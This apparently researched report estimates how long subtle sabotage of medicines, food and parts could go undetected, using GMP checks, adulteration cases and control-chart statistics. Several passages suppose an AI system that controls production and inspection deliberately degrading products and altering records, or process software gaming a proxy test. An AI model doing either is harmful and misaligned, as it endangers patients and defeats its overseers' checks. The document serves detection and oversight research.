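# How long subtle sabotage by automated quality and production systems could go undetected

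## How factories check their products, and what subtle sabotage is

Quality control means deciding whether a product is good enough to sell. Factories that make medicines, foods and engineered parts do this by testing samples, measuring the process while it runs, keeping records, and collecting complaints after the product ships. They cannot test every unit for every fault, because many tests destroy the sample and laboratories can find only the faults their methods detect. So products that are worse than they appear sometimes reach people, and the damage depends heavily on how long the problem goes unnoticed.

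How long subtle sabotage could go undetected matters more now that companies have begun to hand parts of production and inspection to AI systems. Such a system could make a product slightly worse, on purpose or because its designers gave it the wrong target, and it might also run some of the checks that would normally reveal the problem. Any estimate of how long this could last has to begin with existing checks and past cases of people getting past them.

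### One batch, from supplier to patient

A plant that makes tablets for high blood pressure, for example, often gets the active ingredient, the substance that produces the tablet's effect, from another company in another country. The plant makes the tablets in batches, or lots. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*, a batch is produced under a single manufacturing order in one cycle of production and is intended to be uniform within set limits. The plant accepts or rejects the whole batch based on a few samples, so the soundness of that decision depends heavily on the batch being as uniform as intended.

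Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is a set of legally backed rules for how companies make and test medicines and keep records of that work. The US version is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), which the government has amended several times since. The US rules cover nearly every stage at which someone inside the plant could notice a fault.

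The earliest check is at the loading dock. Drums of active ingredient wait in quarantine until the quality control unit, which has the authority to reject anything, has sampled and released them. The plant must run at least one test of its own to confirm that the substance is what the label claims. For purity and strength, it may accept the supplier's report of analysis instead of testing, as long as it checks "at appropriate intervals" that the supplier's results are reliable. So a drum can enter production after a single test by the buyer. In its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* for fiscal 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns against relying on these supplier reports for high-risk ingredients. The agency argues that companies should test every container, and it points to the deaths in The Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan in 2022 and 2023 from medicines that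 contained toxic industrial solvents.

Next, workers weigh the ingredients, mix them and press the tablets. A second person checks each weighing and each addition to the batch. If automated equipment does this work, only one person has to check it, instead of two people being involved. During the run, the plant measures tablet weight, how evenly the powder has mixed, and how quickly a tablet falls apart in liquid, among other things. It also compares the amount of product with the amount the ingredients should have yielded. A result outside the set limits calls for an investigation, since missing or extra material usually means that something went wrong.

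Next, the manufacturer runs release tests on every batch to check that it meets the specification. This is a list of required properties and their limits, such as the right active ingredient, the right strength, and impurities below a ceiling. FDA guidance explains that the manufacturer may sell only batches that pass. But the tests cover only a tiny sample of each batch. FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million, and states that testing alone cannot ensure quality. This is why GMP requires companies to control the whole manufacturing process.

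Before a batch leaves the factory, the quality control unit reads the whole production record. Any unexplained discrepancy must be investigated, along with any other batches that might share the problem. In the European Union, a named individual called the Qualified Person certifies each batch under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015). That person can delegate the work and rely on the company's quality system, but needs "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded", a phrase quoted in *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*. This assurance is hard to get because a reviewer sees only what people and instruments recorded, and can't easily spot a false number that agrees with all the others.

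The factory must keep a reserve sample of each batch, normally until a year after the expiry date. Each sample must be at least twice the amount that the required tests use up, not counting sterility tests. Investigators can test these samples if they later suspect a problem, but the factory's routine check is only a yearly visual examination of samples from selected batches. The factory also tests stored tablets to see how they age, and reviews each product's records at least once a year.

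Once the tablets are on sale, the plant depends on other people to notice faults. The FDA points out that patients usually cannot see, smell or feel that a medicine is faulty. Companies with approved products must alert the agency to a significant quality problem within three working days, and they sent 4,059 such alerts in fiscal 2025. According to the FDA, 60% concerned packaging, physical condition or labels, which are mostly faults that somebody can see. Results outside the specification and problems with ageing made up another 17%. Patients and health professionals sent a further 12,276 quality complaints through MedWatch, the agency's voluntary reporting scheme.

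Reports of harm come in by a separate route, pharmacovigilance, which collects and analyses suspected side effects after a medicine goes on sale. *From Product-Quality Complaints to Patient-Safety Triage* (Cenaj and Llanaj, 2026) reviewed how the two routes connect and found the connection weak. In the main US and European databases, only a minority of reports on suspected biological medicines include batch numbers, and reports on small-molecule drugs, such as most tablets, have them even less often. Without a batch number, a fault in one batch can be mistaken for a problem with the drug itself or missed entirely. Severe poisoning can stand out because the injuries cluster, as they did with contaminated heparin, a blood thinner. Lost strength is much harder to spot. A patient whose blood-pressure tablets are too weak still has high blood pressure, and the doctor may reasonably suspect missed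 doses or a worsening disease.

Outsiders also test products directly. FDA laboratories recently tested more than 160 cough, cold and allergy medicines from 120 sites for diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, the solvents behind the recent deaths. No sample exceeded the safety limit. This is good evidence about those two solvents in those samples, but not about anything else in the bottles. The agency also carried out 1,248 quality inspections in fiscal 2025, and its catalogue lists 5,953 manufacturing sites.

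Food varies more than a purified chemical, people eat much of it within days, and there is seldom a record of who ate which jar. US food companies must have controls against foreseeable hazards, including fraud. FDA's *Economically Motivated Adulteration (Food Fraud)* describes how the agency also looks for fraud through complaints, news articles, inspections and occasional sampling campaigns. In one campaign in 2016 and 2017, the agency tested imported palm oil for Sudan dyes, industrial colourings that can cause cancer, and found them in about 16% of the oil.

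A maker of engineered parts such as bolts can measure the dimensions of every part, but testing a bolt's strength by pulling it apart destroys it. Buyers rely on certificates for the metal, much as the tablet plant relies on its supplier's report. A weak bolt causes no symptoms and holds until it bears an unusual load, which may be years later.

### The detection clock

Five dates describe any episode of this kind:

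- the factory makes the first affected unit
- the first affected unit comes into use
- someone raises the first alarm that something is wrong with the product
- investigators identify the cause
- the maker or a regulator withdraws the product

The detection lag is the time from first use to first alarm. The time to finding the cause and the time to withdrawal need separate figures, and either event can happen first.

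Suppose the plant presses its first weak tablets on 1 March and a patient first takes one on 1 June. On 1 September a clinic reports that several patients' blood pressure has risen since their last refill. The company recalls the tablets on 15 September, and on 1 December investigators trace the fault to a dryer. The detection lag is three months, from first use to alarm. A journalist could truthfully report a delay of six months (from manufacture to alarm), two weeks (from alarm to recall) or nine months (from manufacture to explanation).

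Sources on FDA food recalls differ in this way. *The Food and Drug Administration's Food-Recall Process ...*, an audit by the US health department's (HHS) Office of Inspector General, covers 30 recalls between 2012 and 2015. MPR News' *FDA takes too long to recall tainted food, federal investigators say* (2017) gave the average delay as 57 days, while Food Safety News' *FDA chasing after voluntary recalls but doesn't often take mandatory route* (2018) gave a median of 29. Both figures come from that audit, and a few very slow recalls account for the gap. Jarmon (2018), presenting the findings to a congressional subcommittee, said the recalls began between 9 days before and 303 days after the FDA learned of the hazard. The FDA replied that recalls had begun in less than a week on average, in a statement printed in Quality Assurance Magazine's *FDA Found to Be Lack in Recall Efficacy*.

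These numbers conflict less than they seem to. The auditors picked their 30 cases by judgement from 1,557, so their 57-day figure does not estimate the typical recall, while the FDA averaged over thousands. Just Food reported two more figures from the audit, 165 and 81 days, but these count the days until companies had pulled all the affected items, which happens after a recall begins.

The audit measures delays from the moment the FDA learns of a hazard, so it shows how slowly institutions act on a known hazard but not how long the hazard went undetected. The food might have been on sale for a day or a year before that. In one audited case, the agency found salmonella in a nut-butter plant in 2014. PBS's *Audit* recounts that DNA tests linked the bacteria to people's illnesses within two months, and that the recall took three months more. The recall therefore came about five months after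 the agency found the salmonella, which could have gone undetected for almost any length of time before that.

Figures for detection lag can mislead in two other ways. Staff may close a complaint they could not confirm, and a later account may then date the first alarm either to that complaint or to the one that somebody acted on. Averages also leave out faults that nobody has discovered, which makes detection look quicker than it is.

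### Four ways to spoil a tablet

Subtle sabotage is a change that makes a product worse or less safe while it still appears to meet its requirements. This definition depends only on the effect, so it includes damage that nobody intended. Motive still affects how long the damage lasts. The same tablet plant can illustrate four origins of such damage.

A humidity sensor in the drying room might accidentally be left reading slightly low after a repair. The tablets would then keep more moisture than they should, pass their release tests, and lose strength in the bottle well before the expiry date. Nobody would be hiding anything, and the stored samples would probably show the decline eventually.

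Now suppose that the purchasing manager finds a cheaper, unapproved source for the active ingredient, pockets the difference and files certificates in the approved supplier's name. This is fraud for profit. Its usual form is adulteration, the adding or substituting of a substance that should not be there. (US drug law uses that word more widely. A medicine from a company that breaks GMP counts as "adulterated" even if nothing is wrong with the tablets.)

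In deliberate sabotage, someone aims to cause harm or works to conceal it. For example, a technician with a grudge might weaken part of each batch and alter the records to match. An AI system controlling the same equipment could do the same. US food rules already distinguish between motives. The FDA has one set of rules for adulteration for economic gain and another for acts meant to cause wide-scale harm, such as terrorism.

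In emergent sabotage, nobody intends the harm. For example, a drug company tunes its process-control software to raise the share of batches that pass first time. Over a year, the software settles on tablet-press settings that give excellent results in the laboratory's dissolution test but somewhat worse absorption in patients. Every record is accurate, and the managers are pleased with the figures.

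All four produce a poor tablet with good paperwork, and they may be impossible to tell apart on the day of release. The differences appear when the checks change. A suitable new test would catch the faulty dryer no matter when the plant introduced it. The test would also catch the over-tuned software, at least until the company added it to the software's targets. The damage could then shift to another property that nobody measures. People adapt on purpose, and the FDA observes that those who commit food fraud change their methods in response to enforcement and the available tests. A test that works this year may therefore find nothing next year even though the fraud continues.

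### Human fraud as a guide to AI sabotage

Fraud is the best available comparison for an AI system that tries to spoil a product and hide the damage. Unlike a broken sensor, a fraudster inside a plant knows the tests, works to pass them, and controls some of the paperwork. Investigators and courts have also reconstructed many frauds well enough to date them, and no comparable set of closed cases exists yet for factories run by AI. But the record is biased because it includes only frauds that somebody caught. Outside experts cited by the FDA estimate that food fraud costs $10–15 billion a year, and some more recent estimates are as high as $40 billion. A range that wide is about what one would expect for an activity designed to go unnoticed.

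The comparison is misleading about motive. Fraudsters want money, and most would much prefer that nobody fell ill, because a sick customer brings doctors, inspectors and eventually the police. An AI system that aimed at harm would have no such preference. If it hurt people quickly and recognisably, it would probably be caught sooner than a merchant who dilutes olive oil, because injuries raise alarms. But the merchant has to replace enough of the oil to make a profit, which leaves plenty for a chemist to find. A saboteur with no interest in profit could make a much smaller change, which would be harder to detect.

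Fraud is a weaker guide to emergent sabotage, because nobody is forging the records and anyone who thinks to check them can find accurate data. In that respect, the dryer with the faulty sensor is a closer comparison. Unlike an accident, though, over-tuned software tends to drift towards whatever the tests miss.

Fraud also needs other people. The purchasing manager's supplier knows about it, an auditor might query the invoice, and colleagues may talk after they resign. The manager probably can't tamper with the laboratory's instruments or rewrite the batch record either. If one AI system ran the presses, the instruments and the record, it could tamper with all of them without an accomplice.

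## Release tests and the adulterants that passed them

A batch that passes its release tests has met its specification, but the maker does not know what else is in it. Nobody can test for every possible substance, so impurity limits cover only those that somebody expected. A harmful substance that nobody expected can pass the tests if it leaves the specified properties unchanged.

Some of those properties are also proxies for the quality people want. The tablet plant can't give part of every batch to volunteers, so it uses a dissolution test to predict how much of the drug will reach a patient's blood. The test is normally a good predictor, but it stopped being one with the over-tuned software in the earlier example.

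Everstine (2013), in *Economically motivated adulteration*, had 46 food scientists judge the standard tests for 449 food ingredients to find out how many tests are weak in this way. The tests came from the *Food Chemicals Codex*, a reference work that buyers and sellers use to check what they are trading. The reviewers scored how specific each assay (a test of purity or strength) was. Only about a fifth of the ingredients scored above 3, the midpoint of the scale, even though ingredients with several assays got extra credit. These scores are opinions, usually from one reviewer per ingredient, and reviewers who scored the same ingredient sometimes disagreed badly. The reviewers also thought that adulteration would be more than moderately detectable from the way the finished food turned out for only 13% of ingredients.

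### Melamine in Chinese milk

Dairies want milk with plenty of protein, partly because a low figure suggests that someone has added water. In 2008, the standard protein test in China measured nitrogen. Protein contains nitrogen in a fairly constant proportion, while the fat, sugar and water in milk contain almost none. The Kjeldahl method, which dates from 1883, therefore estimates protein by breaking down a sample, measuring its nitrogen and multiplying by a fixed number. It is cheap, and it is roughly accurate for unadulterated milk.

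The multiplication assumes that all the nitrogen came from protein. Melamine, a cheap industrial chemical used in laminates and glues, also contains a lot of nitrogen. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009) explains that the usual protein tests cannot distinguish melamine's nitrogen from protein's. People at milk-collecting stations watered down the milk and added melamine, which kept the protein reading acceptable. Laboratories could run the required test perfectly and still miss the adulteration. They had no routine test for melamine because nobody expected to find it in milk.

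The weakness of the nitrogen test was public knowledge well before the milk scandal, but the test stayed in use. In 1990 the owners of a Minnesota grain company pleaded guilty to adding urea, which is rich in nitrogen like melamine, to wheat to raise its measured protein content. Melamine in pet food caused kidney failure in animals in South Korea in 2004 and in the United States in 2007, when companies recalled more than 150 brands.

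Sanlu, a large dairy firm in Shijiazhuang, was at the centre of the scandal. It began to receive complaints about sick infants in December 2007, according to a State Council inquiry described in China Daily's *Probe finds producer knew of toxic milk for months* (2008). The first known death came on 1 May 2008. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese dairy exec I knew of problems* (2009) reports that Sanlu's head, Tian Wenhua, later told a court she learned of the complaints in mid-May. The inquiry found that the company did not test its formula until June, when it discovered the melamine. Scientific American's *Again with the melamine* dates that discovery to early August, but it repeats the first press reports, and the inquiry's date is probably more accurate.

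On 2 August Sanlu told the city government about the problem. *Melamine tainted milk crisis spirals in China* (Food Ingredients First, 2008) reports that Fonterra, Sanlu's New Zealand part-owner, says it also first heard of the problem that day and pushed hard for an immediate recall. City officials waited until 9 September to tell their superiors. That day, a Shanghai newspaper reported that 14 infants in Gansu Province had kidney stones after drinking one brand of formula. Sanlu recalled its formula on 11 September.

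It therefore took about six months from the first complaints to find the cause, and about nine to issue a recall. The detection lag is much less certain because nobody knows when the adulteration began. Everstine cites reports that sellers of "protein powders" for milk may have been using melamine since 2006. If so, the lag was between one and two years. The early doses may have been smaller, since the practice seems to have intensified in 2008 as feed prices rose and farmers got less for their milk.

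By 1 December 2008 the Chinese authorities had counted 294,000 affected children, of whom 51,900 had needed hospital treatment and six had died. The median melamine level in 40 packets of Sanlu powder that investigators collected from homes was about 1,900 times the limit that most countries later set for infant food, so any laboratory that tested for melamine would have found it easily. But the harm built up slowly and often without symptoms. Among 2,085 children whom doctors screened, 17% had stones, and only a quarter of those had symptoms. In a separate group, infants with stones had been drinking the formula for a median of eight months.

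Everstine also checked whether anyone could have detected the fraud from China's dairy statistics, since watered milk should appear as more milk than the cows could give. The figures had some oddities, such as a slightly higher ratio of protein to fat in 2008 than in the years on either side. But nothing in them would clearly have revealed the fraud, possibly because officials recorded milk volumes after the water was added.

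### Diethylene glycol in medicines

Medicinal syrups need a thick, sweet liquid as a base, usually glycerine or propylene glycol. Diethylene glycol, an industrial solvent found in antifreeze and brake fluid, costs less and destroys the kidneys. It killed 107 people in the United States in 1937, and *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children* counts at least 15 major outbreaks since then. A syrup can contain the right amount of its active ingredient, and pass a test for it, even though its base is poisonous.

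In 2022 diethylene glycol reached The Gambia in imported medicines. *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications* (Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues, 2023) traces the contaminated products to imports of 21 June. The first children fell ill soon afterwards, and on 26 July a kidney specialist at the country's only teaching hospital alerted the health ministry to a cluster of kidney failure. It took longer to connect the illness to a product. Many of the children had started with fever or vomiting, as in an ordinary infection, and nearly half of those whose carers gave interviews had taken four or more medicines.

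On 7 September the ministry told the public to stop using paracetamol syrups, and on 16 September it added syrups of promethazine, an allergy and nausea medicine. On 4 October it suspended imports from Maiden Pharmaceuticals, an Indian company, and by the next day laboratories had found diethylene glycol and the related ethylene glycol in four of the company's products. Teams went from house to house to collect the bottles. *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* (Bittaye, Byakika-Tusiime and colleagues, 2025) reports 82 cases and 66 deaths.

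The doctor raised the alarm five weeks after the import date, the first public warning about a medicine came after 11 weeks, and the ministry acted against the manufacturer after 15. Strictly, a detection lag ends with an alarm about the product, so 11 weeks is the fairer figure. The difference matters because at least 30 children had died by 12 August.

The Indian case of 2025 went faster once someone suspected the syrup. On 20 August a 13-month-old boy in Chhindwara district, Madhya Pradesh, came down with a cold, and a doctor prescribed a cough syrup called Coldrif. By his third day on it he had stopped urinating. Scroll's *How adulterated cough syrup killed Madhya Pradesh's children* reports that he was among the first cases officials noticed, and that they began to suspect the syrup in late September.

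The factory was in another state, Tamil Nadu, whose drug control department described its response in South First's *‘Leaking equipment and non-pharma materials’* (2025). Madhya Pradesh contacted the department at 3:37 pm on 1 October, a public holiday, and inspectors started work at 4 pm. Scroll dates the laboratory result to 2 October, South First to 3 October. The sample contained 48.6% diethylene glycol, nearly 500 times the permissible limit. Tamil Nadu ordered a recall on 3 October, and the World Health Organization (WHO) issued an international alert ten days later (Eglovitch, *WHO raises alert over DEG-contaminated cough syrups in India*, 2025). Officials had taken about five weeks to suspect the syrup, and a laboratory then took a day or two to confirm the contamination. By the time Hindustan Times published *SC rejects bail plea of doctor accused of prescribing cough syrup* (2026),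 26 children had died.

Melamine and the contaminant in heparin passed tests that could not detect them, and makers of the blood-pressure drug valsartan had no test for the carcinogen that formed in their process. Coldrif was a different kind of failure, because India already required manufacturers to test their raw materials. Inspectors found that the company, Sresan Pharmaceuticals, had used propylene glycol of non-pharmaceutical grade that contained the poison. Either nobody ran a suitable test on that solvent or somebody ignored the result, so a better test would not have helped.

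The courts have to decide whether anyone at the factory knew. *Coldriff Cough Syrup Deaths* (Pahwa, 2026) reports that in July a court granted bail to the registered proprietor of a firm that supplied diethylene glycol.

Skipped tests are not limited to one factory. In a warning letter, the FDA (2023) told a maker of children's toothpaste and hand sanitiser that it had not shown adequate testing of its high-risk ingredients for diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol. Bastani and colleagues point out that poorer countries may lack the people and money to test imports themselves, and that exporters may face looser rules for medicines they sell abroad. *Rapid screening of ethylene glycol and diethylene glycol in raw materials* describes low-cost field tests that might help importing countries.

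Testing the wrong samples can do as much damage as not testing. On 1 October, according to NDTV, a minister announced that a preliminary investigation had found no contamination in "the syrup", and later explained that the remark covered only three medicines. Two days later the health ministry said that nine samples, six from the central regulator and three from the state, were free of the solvents. Scroll took these to be samples of the suspect syrups, but ministry sources told The Tribune's *Cough syrup deaths* that the central regulator's six were other medicines the children had taken, such as antibiotics. The sources' account is more plausible, because a laboratory looking for diethylene glycol would be unlikely to miss it in a liquid that was nearly half diethylene glycol. ThePrint cites media reports of a similar mix-up at the state laboratory. So for a day or two, parents had an official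 assurance based on tests of the wrong medicines.

Release tests in China, The Gambia and India failed to detect the adulterants, which were discovered only after children fell ill. Whether discovery took weeks or months depended mostly on how quickly the substance harmed people. A less toxic adulterant could have stayed in any of these products for much longer.

### Who discovers food fraud

Collections of food-fraud cases contain little information about how long frauds typically last. Everstine searched the literature and the media and found 137 incidents since 1980. The published count sorts them by type of food and by where the adulteration happened, but it doesn't break them down by who found them or give an average duration. The FDA's overview of food fraud includes estimates of cost but not of duration. The individual case histories are more informative, and the table below draws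 on both sources.

| Fraud | Who noticed | What is known about duration |
|---|---|---|
| Beef for New York City schools, bulked out with filler and water | New owners, from company records (1986) | At least five years |
| "100% apple juice" with little or no apple in it | An investigator who followed a shipment (1982) | About four years after the company reportedly had reason for doubt |
| Chinese infant formula with very little protein or fat | Parents who sent samples to a health centre (2004) | Malnourished infants had been reaching hospitals for at least a year |
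| Pine nuts of a non-food species | Consumers with a bitter taste in their mouths | Reports ran from 2008 to 2012 |
| Austrian wine with diethylene glycol | A tax inspector (1985) | No figure |
| Counterfeit infant formula in California | Parents who disliked its look and smell (1995) | No figure |

These cases are too few, and too likely to have been remembered for being unusual, to support an average. Even so, a routine test started the investigation in strikingly few of them. In the most instructive case, wine producers used too little diethylene glycol to cause short-term illness, and wine laboratories had no reason to test for it. The fraud came out because a producer had claimed tax refunds on large quantities of the solvent. Everstine thinks it could otherwise have gone on for much longer.

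Tests do find fraud when buyers know what to look for. Honey packers know that people dilute honey with syrup, and in a survey of US packers, 71% of the firms that tested for adulteration had found it.

Attacks on food that aim to hurt people are much rarer than fraud. Everstine cites fewer than 30 documented cases in the United States since 1960, a count that also includes attacks on water and over-the-counter medicines. People generally discover these attacks the same way they discover ordinary food poisoning, through clinics, laboratories and complaints. In the largest case, a religious cult put salmonella in restaurant salad bars in Oregon in 1984 and made more than 700 people ill.

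If an AI system degraded a product for no profit and without making anyone obviously ill, there would be no cluster of patients to expose it, and perhaps no suspicious tax refund or unusually cheap supplier. A dairy that tuned its software to maximise protein readings could end up rewarding whatever raised the nitrogen, even if nobody intended fraud.

### How the specifications changed

After 2008, China, the United States, the European Union and others set limits for melamine in food, and many countries began testing Chinese imports for it. These measures made the fraud much riskier but did not end it. Common Dreams (2010) reports that Shanghai authorities shut down a dairy company whose condensed milk and milk powder contained melamine, and that officials had allegedly waited almost a year to warn the public.

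Other adulterators switched to a different ingredient. In 2009 Chinese dairy products turned out to contain hydrolysed leather protein, which is made from animal skins and also raises the protein reading, but which a test for melamine would not reveal. Sellers of animal feed had earlier added urea routinely until buyers began to test for it, and melamine came later. Each new test covered only one substance, so sellers still had a reason to add others that raised the protein reading.

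India also responded to the Coldrif deaths with a specific rule. A minister told parliament that manufacturers must now test finished oral liquids for diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol before sale, in addition to existing raw-material tests, according to ThePrint's *More than 700 cough syrup manufacturers subjected to intense audit* (2025). The rule is sensible because diethylene glycol has turned up in medicines repeatedly since 1937, and a second test gives the factory another chance to catch a contaminated drum of solvent.

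The rule covers only two named solvents, so a different poison in the same syrup could still pass. Regulators usually learn which substance to name only after it has harmed people, and a saboteur who can read the specification knows which substances to avoid. Untargeted tests, which compare a sample with a known good one, are meant to get around this problem. The manufacturer has first responsibility for the new test on finished syrups, as it does for the old one on raw materials.

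## Sampling and control charts: how small a change can stay hidden

The checks on milk and cough syrup failed because laboratories measured the wrong thing or because nobody ran the right test. But even when a factory measures the right property with a good instrument and records the results honestly, a change can go unnoticed for a while. The faulty units may be so rare that none ends up in the sample, or the change may be smaller than the ordinary variation between batches. Statisticians have formulas for how many batches are likely to pass before such a change is detected, and that number is easy to convert into weeks or years.

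### Faults in a few units

If a fraction p of the units in a large batch are faulty, a unit picked at random has a 1 − p chance of being sound. Each further pick has the same chance, so the probability that the factory tests a sample of n units, finds no faults and ships the batch is (1 − p)^n.

The FDA gives the example of a sample of 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If one tablet in 100 is faulty, the batch contains 20,000 bad tablets, and the sample contains none of them 37% of the time. If one in 10,000 is faulty, the batch still contains 200 bad tablets, and the sample contains none of them 99% of the time.

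To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad tablet, the inspector needs to test about 3/p tablets, where p is the fraction that are bad and is small. That is about 300 tablets for a fault in one tablet in 100, and about 30,000 for a fault in one in 10,000. The formula comes from setting the chance of a miss in a sample of n tablets, (1 − p)^n, to 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is almost exactly −3, and for small p the denominator is very close to −p. The size of the batch hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

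A machine can check every tablet if the test does no damage, as with weighing. But dissolution tests use up the tablets tested, and sterility tests use up the vials. If one vial in a batch of 10,000 is contaminated, the 3/p rule does not work, because it gives a sample size of 30,000. The chance of finding the contaminated vial equals the share of the batch that the laboratory opens, so a 95% chance requires opening 9,500 vials, which leaves 500 to sell.

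The FDA accepts this limit. It explained in the Federal Register that there is no practical way to show that a whole lot is sterile without destroying every item in it. Manufacturers therefore rely mainly on validation, which means demonstrating that the process reliably produces sterile product, and use the sterility test as support. That is reasonable, but a validation applies only to the process as it was at the time. If someone later changes the process without telling anyone, detecting contamination depends much more on the sterility test, which is weak. FDA guidance on sterile medicines gives the example of a 10,000-unit lot in which 0.1% of the units are contaminated. A test of 20 units will pass that lot 98% of the time. Even when 10% of the units are contaminated, the test misses the problem about one time in ten.

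A fault that recurs in every batch gives the laboratory more chances to find it. If a fraction p of units is faulty, the laboratory has to test 1/p units on average to find a faulty one. If it tests 20 units per batch, a fault in one unit in 1,000 would take an average of 50 batches to find, or three months in a plant that makes 200 batches a year. A fault in one unit in 10,000 would take 500 batches, or two and a half years. A 95% chance of finding the fault would require about three times as many batches.

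A positive result helps only if somebody believes it. A second sample of 20 from the lot in the FDA's example would also pass 98% of the time, so a clean retest is almost no evidence that the first result was a mistake, although it might look like proof. The guidance therefore allows a new test only when there is conclusive evidence that the laboratory caused the contamination. It also warns that a factory with a poor test laboratory may blame the laboratory for real contamination.

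The formula assumes that the inspector picks units at random and that the test never misses a faulty one. Faults often cluster, for example after a machine jams. The FDA recommends taking samples from the beginning, middle and end of a run, and around any interruption.

### Changes in every unit

If a change affects every tablet, any sample will contain it, but it may be hard to recognise. Suppose the tablets should contain 100 mg of the active ingredient, the specification allows 95 to 105 mg, and the measured strength of sound batches varies around 100 mg with a standard deviation (SD, the typical spread of the results) of 1 mg. If something lowers the average to 99.5 mg, almost every batch will still pass, and a result of 99.5 mg is ordinary for a sound batch too. The loss is visible only in a series of results over time.

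A control chart monitors that run. For the original version, which Walter Shewhart introduced in the 1920s, the plant collects results from a period when it is confident that the process is sound, and calculates their average and SD. It draws one line three SDs above the average and another three SDs below, here at 103 and 97 mg. It then plots each new batch and investigates any point outside the lines. A sound process produces a point outside these lines 0.27% of the time, or once in 370 points (Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does, 2019, *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance*). At 200 batches a year, that is a false alarm roughly every 22 months.

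The Shewhart chart is good at catching large, sudden changes. But it treats each point separately, so a small change triggers few additional alarms. With the average at 99.5 mg, only about one batch in 155 would fall outside the control limits. The plant would wait nine months on average for an alarm, and might then dismiss it as false.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations until they amount to something. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university course, sets out the procedure for detecting a rise:

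1. Express the new result as a number of SDs above or below the target.
2. Subtract a fixed allowance, k, which should be half the size of the shift that the plant wants to detect.
3. Add the answer to a running total.
4. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a limit, h.

While the process is sound, the allowance, k, pulls the total down at each step, and it stays near zero. After an upward shift larger than k, the deviations exceed the allowance on average and the total climbs. A second total, with the signs reversed, detects a fall in the process mean.

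In Bourazas's worked example, k is 0.25, h is about 5.6, and the average rises by 0.45 SDs (measured in the SD of the sample averages) from the 11th sample onwards. These are the samples around the change:

| Sample | Result, in SDs from target | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.57 |
| 11 | 2.09 | 3.40 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 4.14 |
| 13 | 2.90 | 6.79 |

The total passes the limit at the 13th sample, the third after the change. None of these results is more than three SDs from the target, so a Shewhart chart would not have raised an alarm. Catching the change within three samples was lucky. A standard formula by the statistician David Siegmund, given in the same course, puts the average delay for this chart and shift at about 22 samples.

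### The size of the shift and the delay

The best possible chart detects a shift after about ln(A) / (d²/2) batches, where d is the size of the shift in standard deviations and A is the average number of batches between false alarms.

The formula compares the evidence that each batch supplies with the evidence that an alarm requires. Suppose a batch gives a result x, in SDs from the target. If the results follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the logarithm of the odds in favour of "the average has moved to d" over "the average is still zero" changes by dx − d²/2. Once the shift has really happened, x is d on average, so each batch adds d² − d²/2, which is d²/2. (The CUSUM chart adds up the same quantity divided by d, which is why the best allowance is half the shift.)

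A sound process will occasionally produce a run of results that looks like a shift. Evidence that wrongly favors a shift by A to 1 turns up very roughly once in A batches, so a chart that should go A batches between false alarms has to wait until the logarithm of the odds reaches about ln(A). *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same reasoning to words instead of batches, to detect when a language model starts to make things up. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives a general version for results that do not follow a bell curve, replacing d²/2 with a broader measure of the difference between results before and after the shift.

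The mathematician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no method can do better than this in the limit where false alarms become extremely rare (reviewed in Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). Real factories are not at that limit, so the table checks the approximation against Siegmund's formula for A = 10,000 and a plant that makes 200 batches a year. A plant that runs 50 such charts would still have about one false alarm a year, even though each chart averages only one in 10,000 batches, or 50 years.

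| Shift, in SDs | Approximation | CUSUM tuned to that shift | CUSUM with the common setting, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 batches (5 weeks) | 15 (4 weeks) | 15 (4 weeks) |
| 0.5 | 74 (4 months) | 49 (3 months) | 73 (4 months) |
| 0.25 | 295 (18 months) | 153 (9 months) | 524 (2.6 years) |
| 0.1 | 1,842 (9 years) | 605 (3 years) | 2,825 (14 years) |

The approximation is poor for small shifts, though it is good for large ones. For a shift of 0.1 SDs, it gives 9 years, but detection would take about 3 years with a chart tuned to exactly that shift and about 14 with the common setting. The common setting is much more likely, because few plants would tune a chart to a change that small. A Shewhart chart with the same rate of false alarms would be slower still, taking almost eight years to detect a shift of half an SD.

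Accepting more false alarms shortens the delay only modestly, because the delay depends on the logarithm of A. Allowing ten times as many false alarms cuts the approximate delay by a quarter. Halving the SD, with a steadier process or a better instrument, cuts it by three quarters, because the same loss of strength is then twice as many SDs.

The practical effect of a shift also depends on the size of the SD. In the tablet example, a shift of 0.1 SDs is a tenth of a milligram in 100, which would make no difference to any patient even if it lasted 14 years. The long delays are more worrying where the natural variation is large. If the strength of a plant extract has an SD of 10% from batch to batch, a drop of a quarter of an SD is a loss of 2.5%, and the common chart would take more than two and a half years to reveal it.

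### Assumptions behind the delays

The table's figures assume that the shift happens suddenly and then stays the same size, that the plant charts the property that changed, and that someone investigates the alarm. With the over-tuned tablet-press software, for instance, a chart of dissolution results would have tracked the wrong property.

Control charts also assume that each result is independent of the one before. In practice, neighbouring batches are often similar because they share a drum of ingredient or a machine setting. Bourazas reports that a CUSUM chart designed to give one false alarm every 200 results gives one every 38 when neighbouring results have a moderate positive correlation (0.5). Staff faced with that many false alarms will probably start to ignore them, or widen the limits until they stop, which makes real shifts harder to detect. The standard remedy is to model the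 correlation and chart the difference between each result and the model's prediction.

Finally, the formulas treat the plant's normal average as known exactly, but the plant has to estimate it. An average of 50 batches is uncertain by about 0.14 SDs, so a plant with that much history can't tell a shift of 0.1 SDs from an error in its estimate. Even an average of 500 batches, which is two and a half years of production, is uncertain by about 0.04 SDs. The three-year figure for the smallest shift is therefore optimistic for almost any real plant.

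### Drifting baselines

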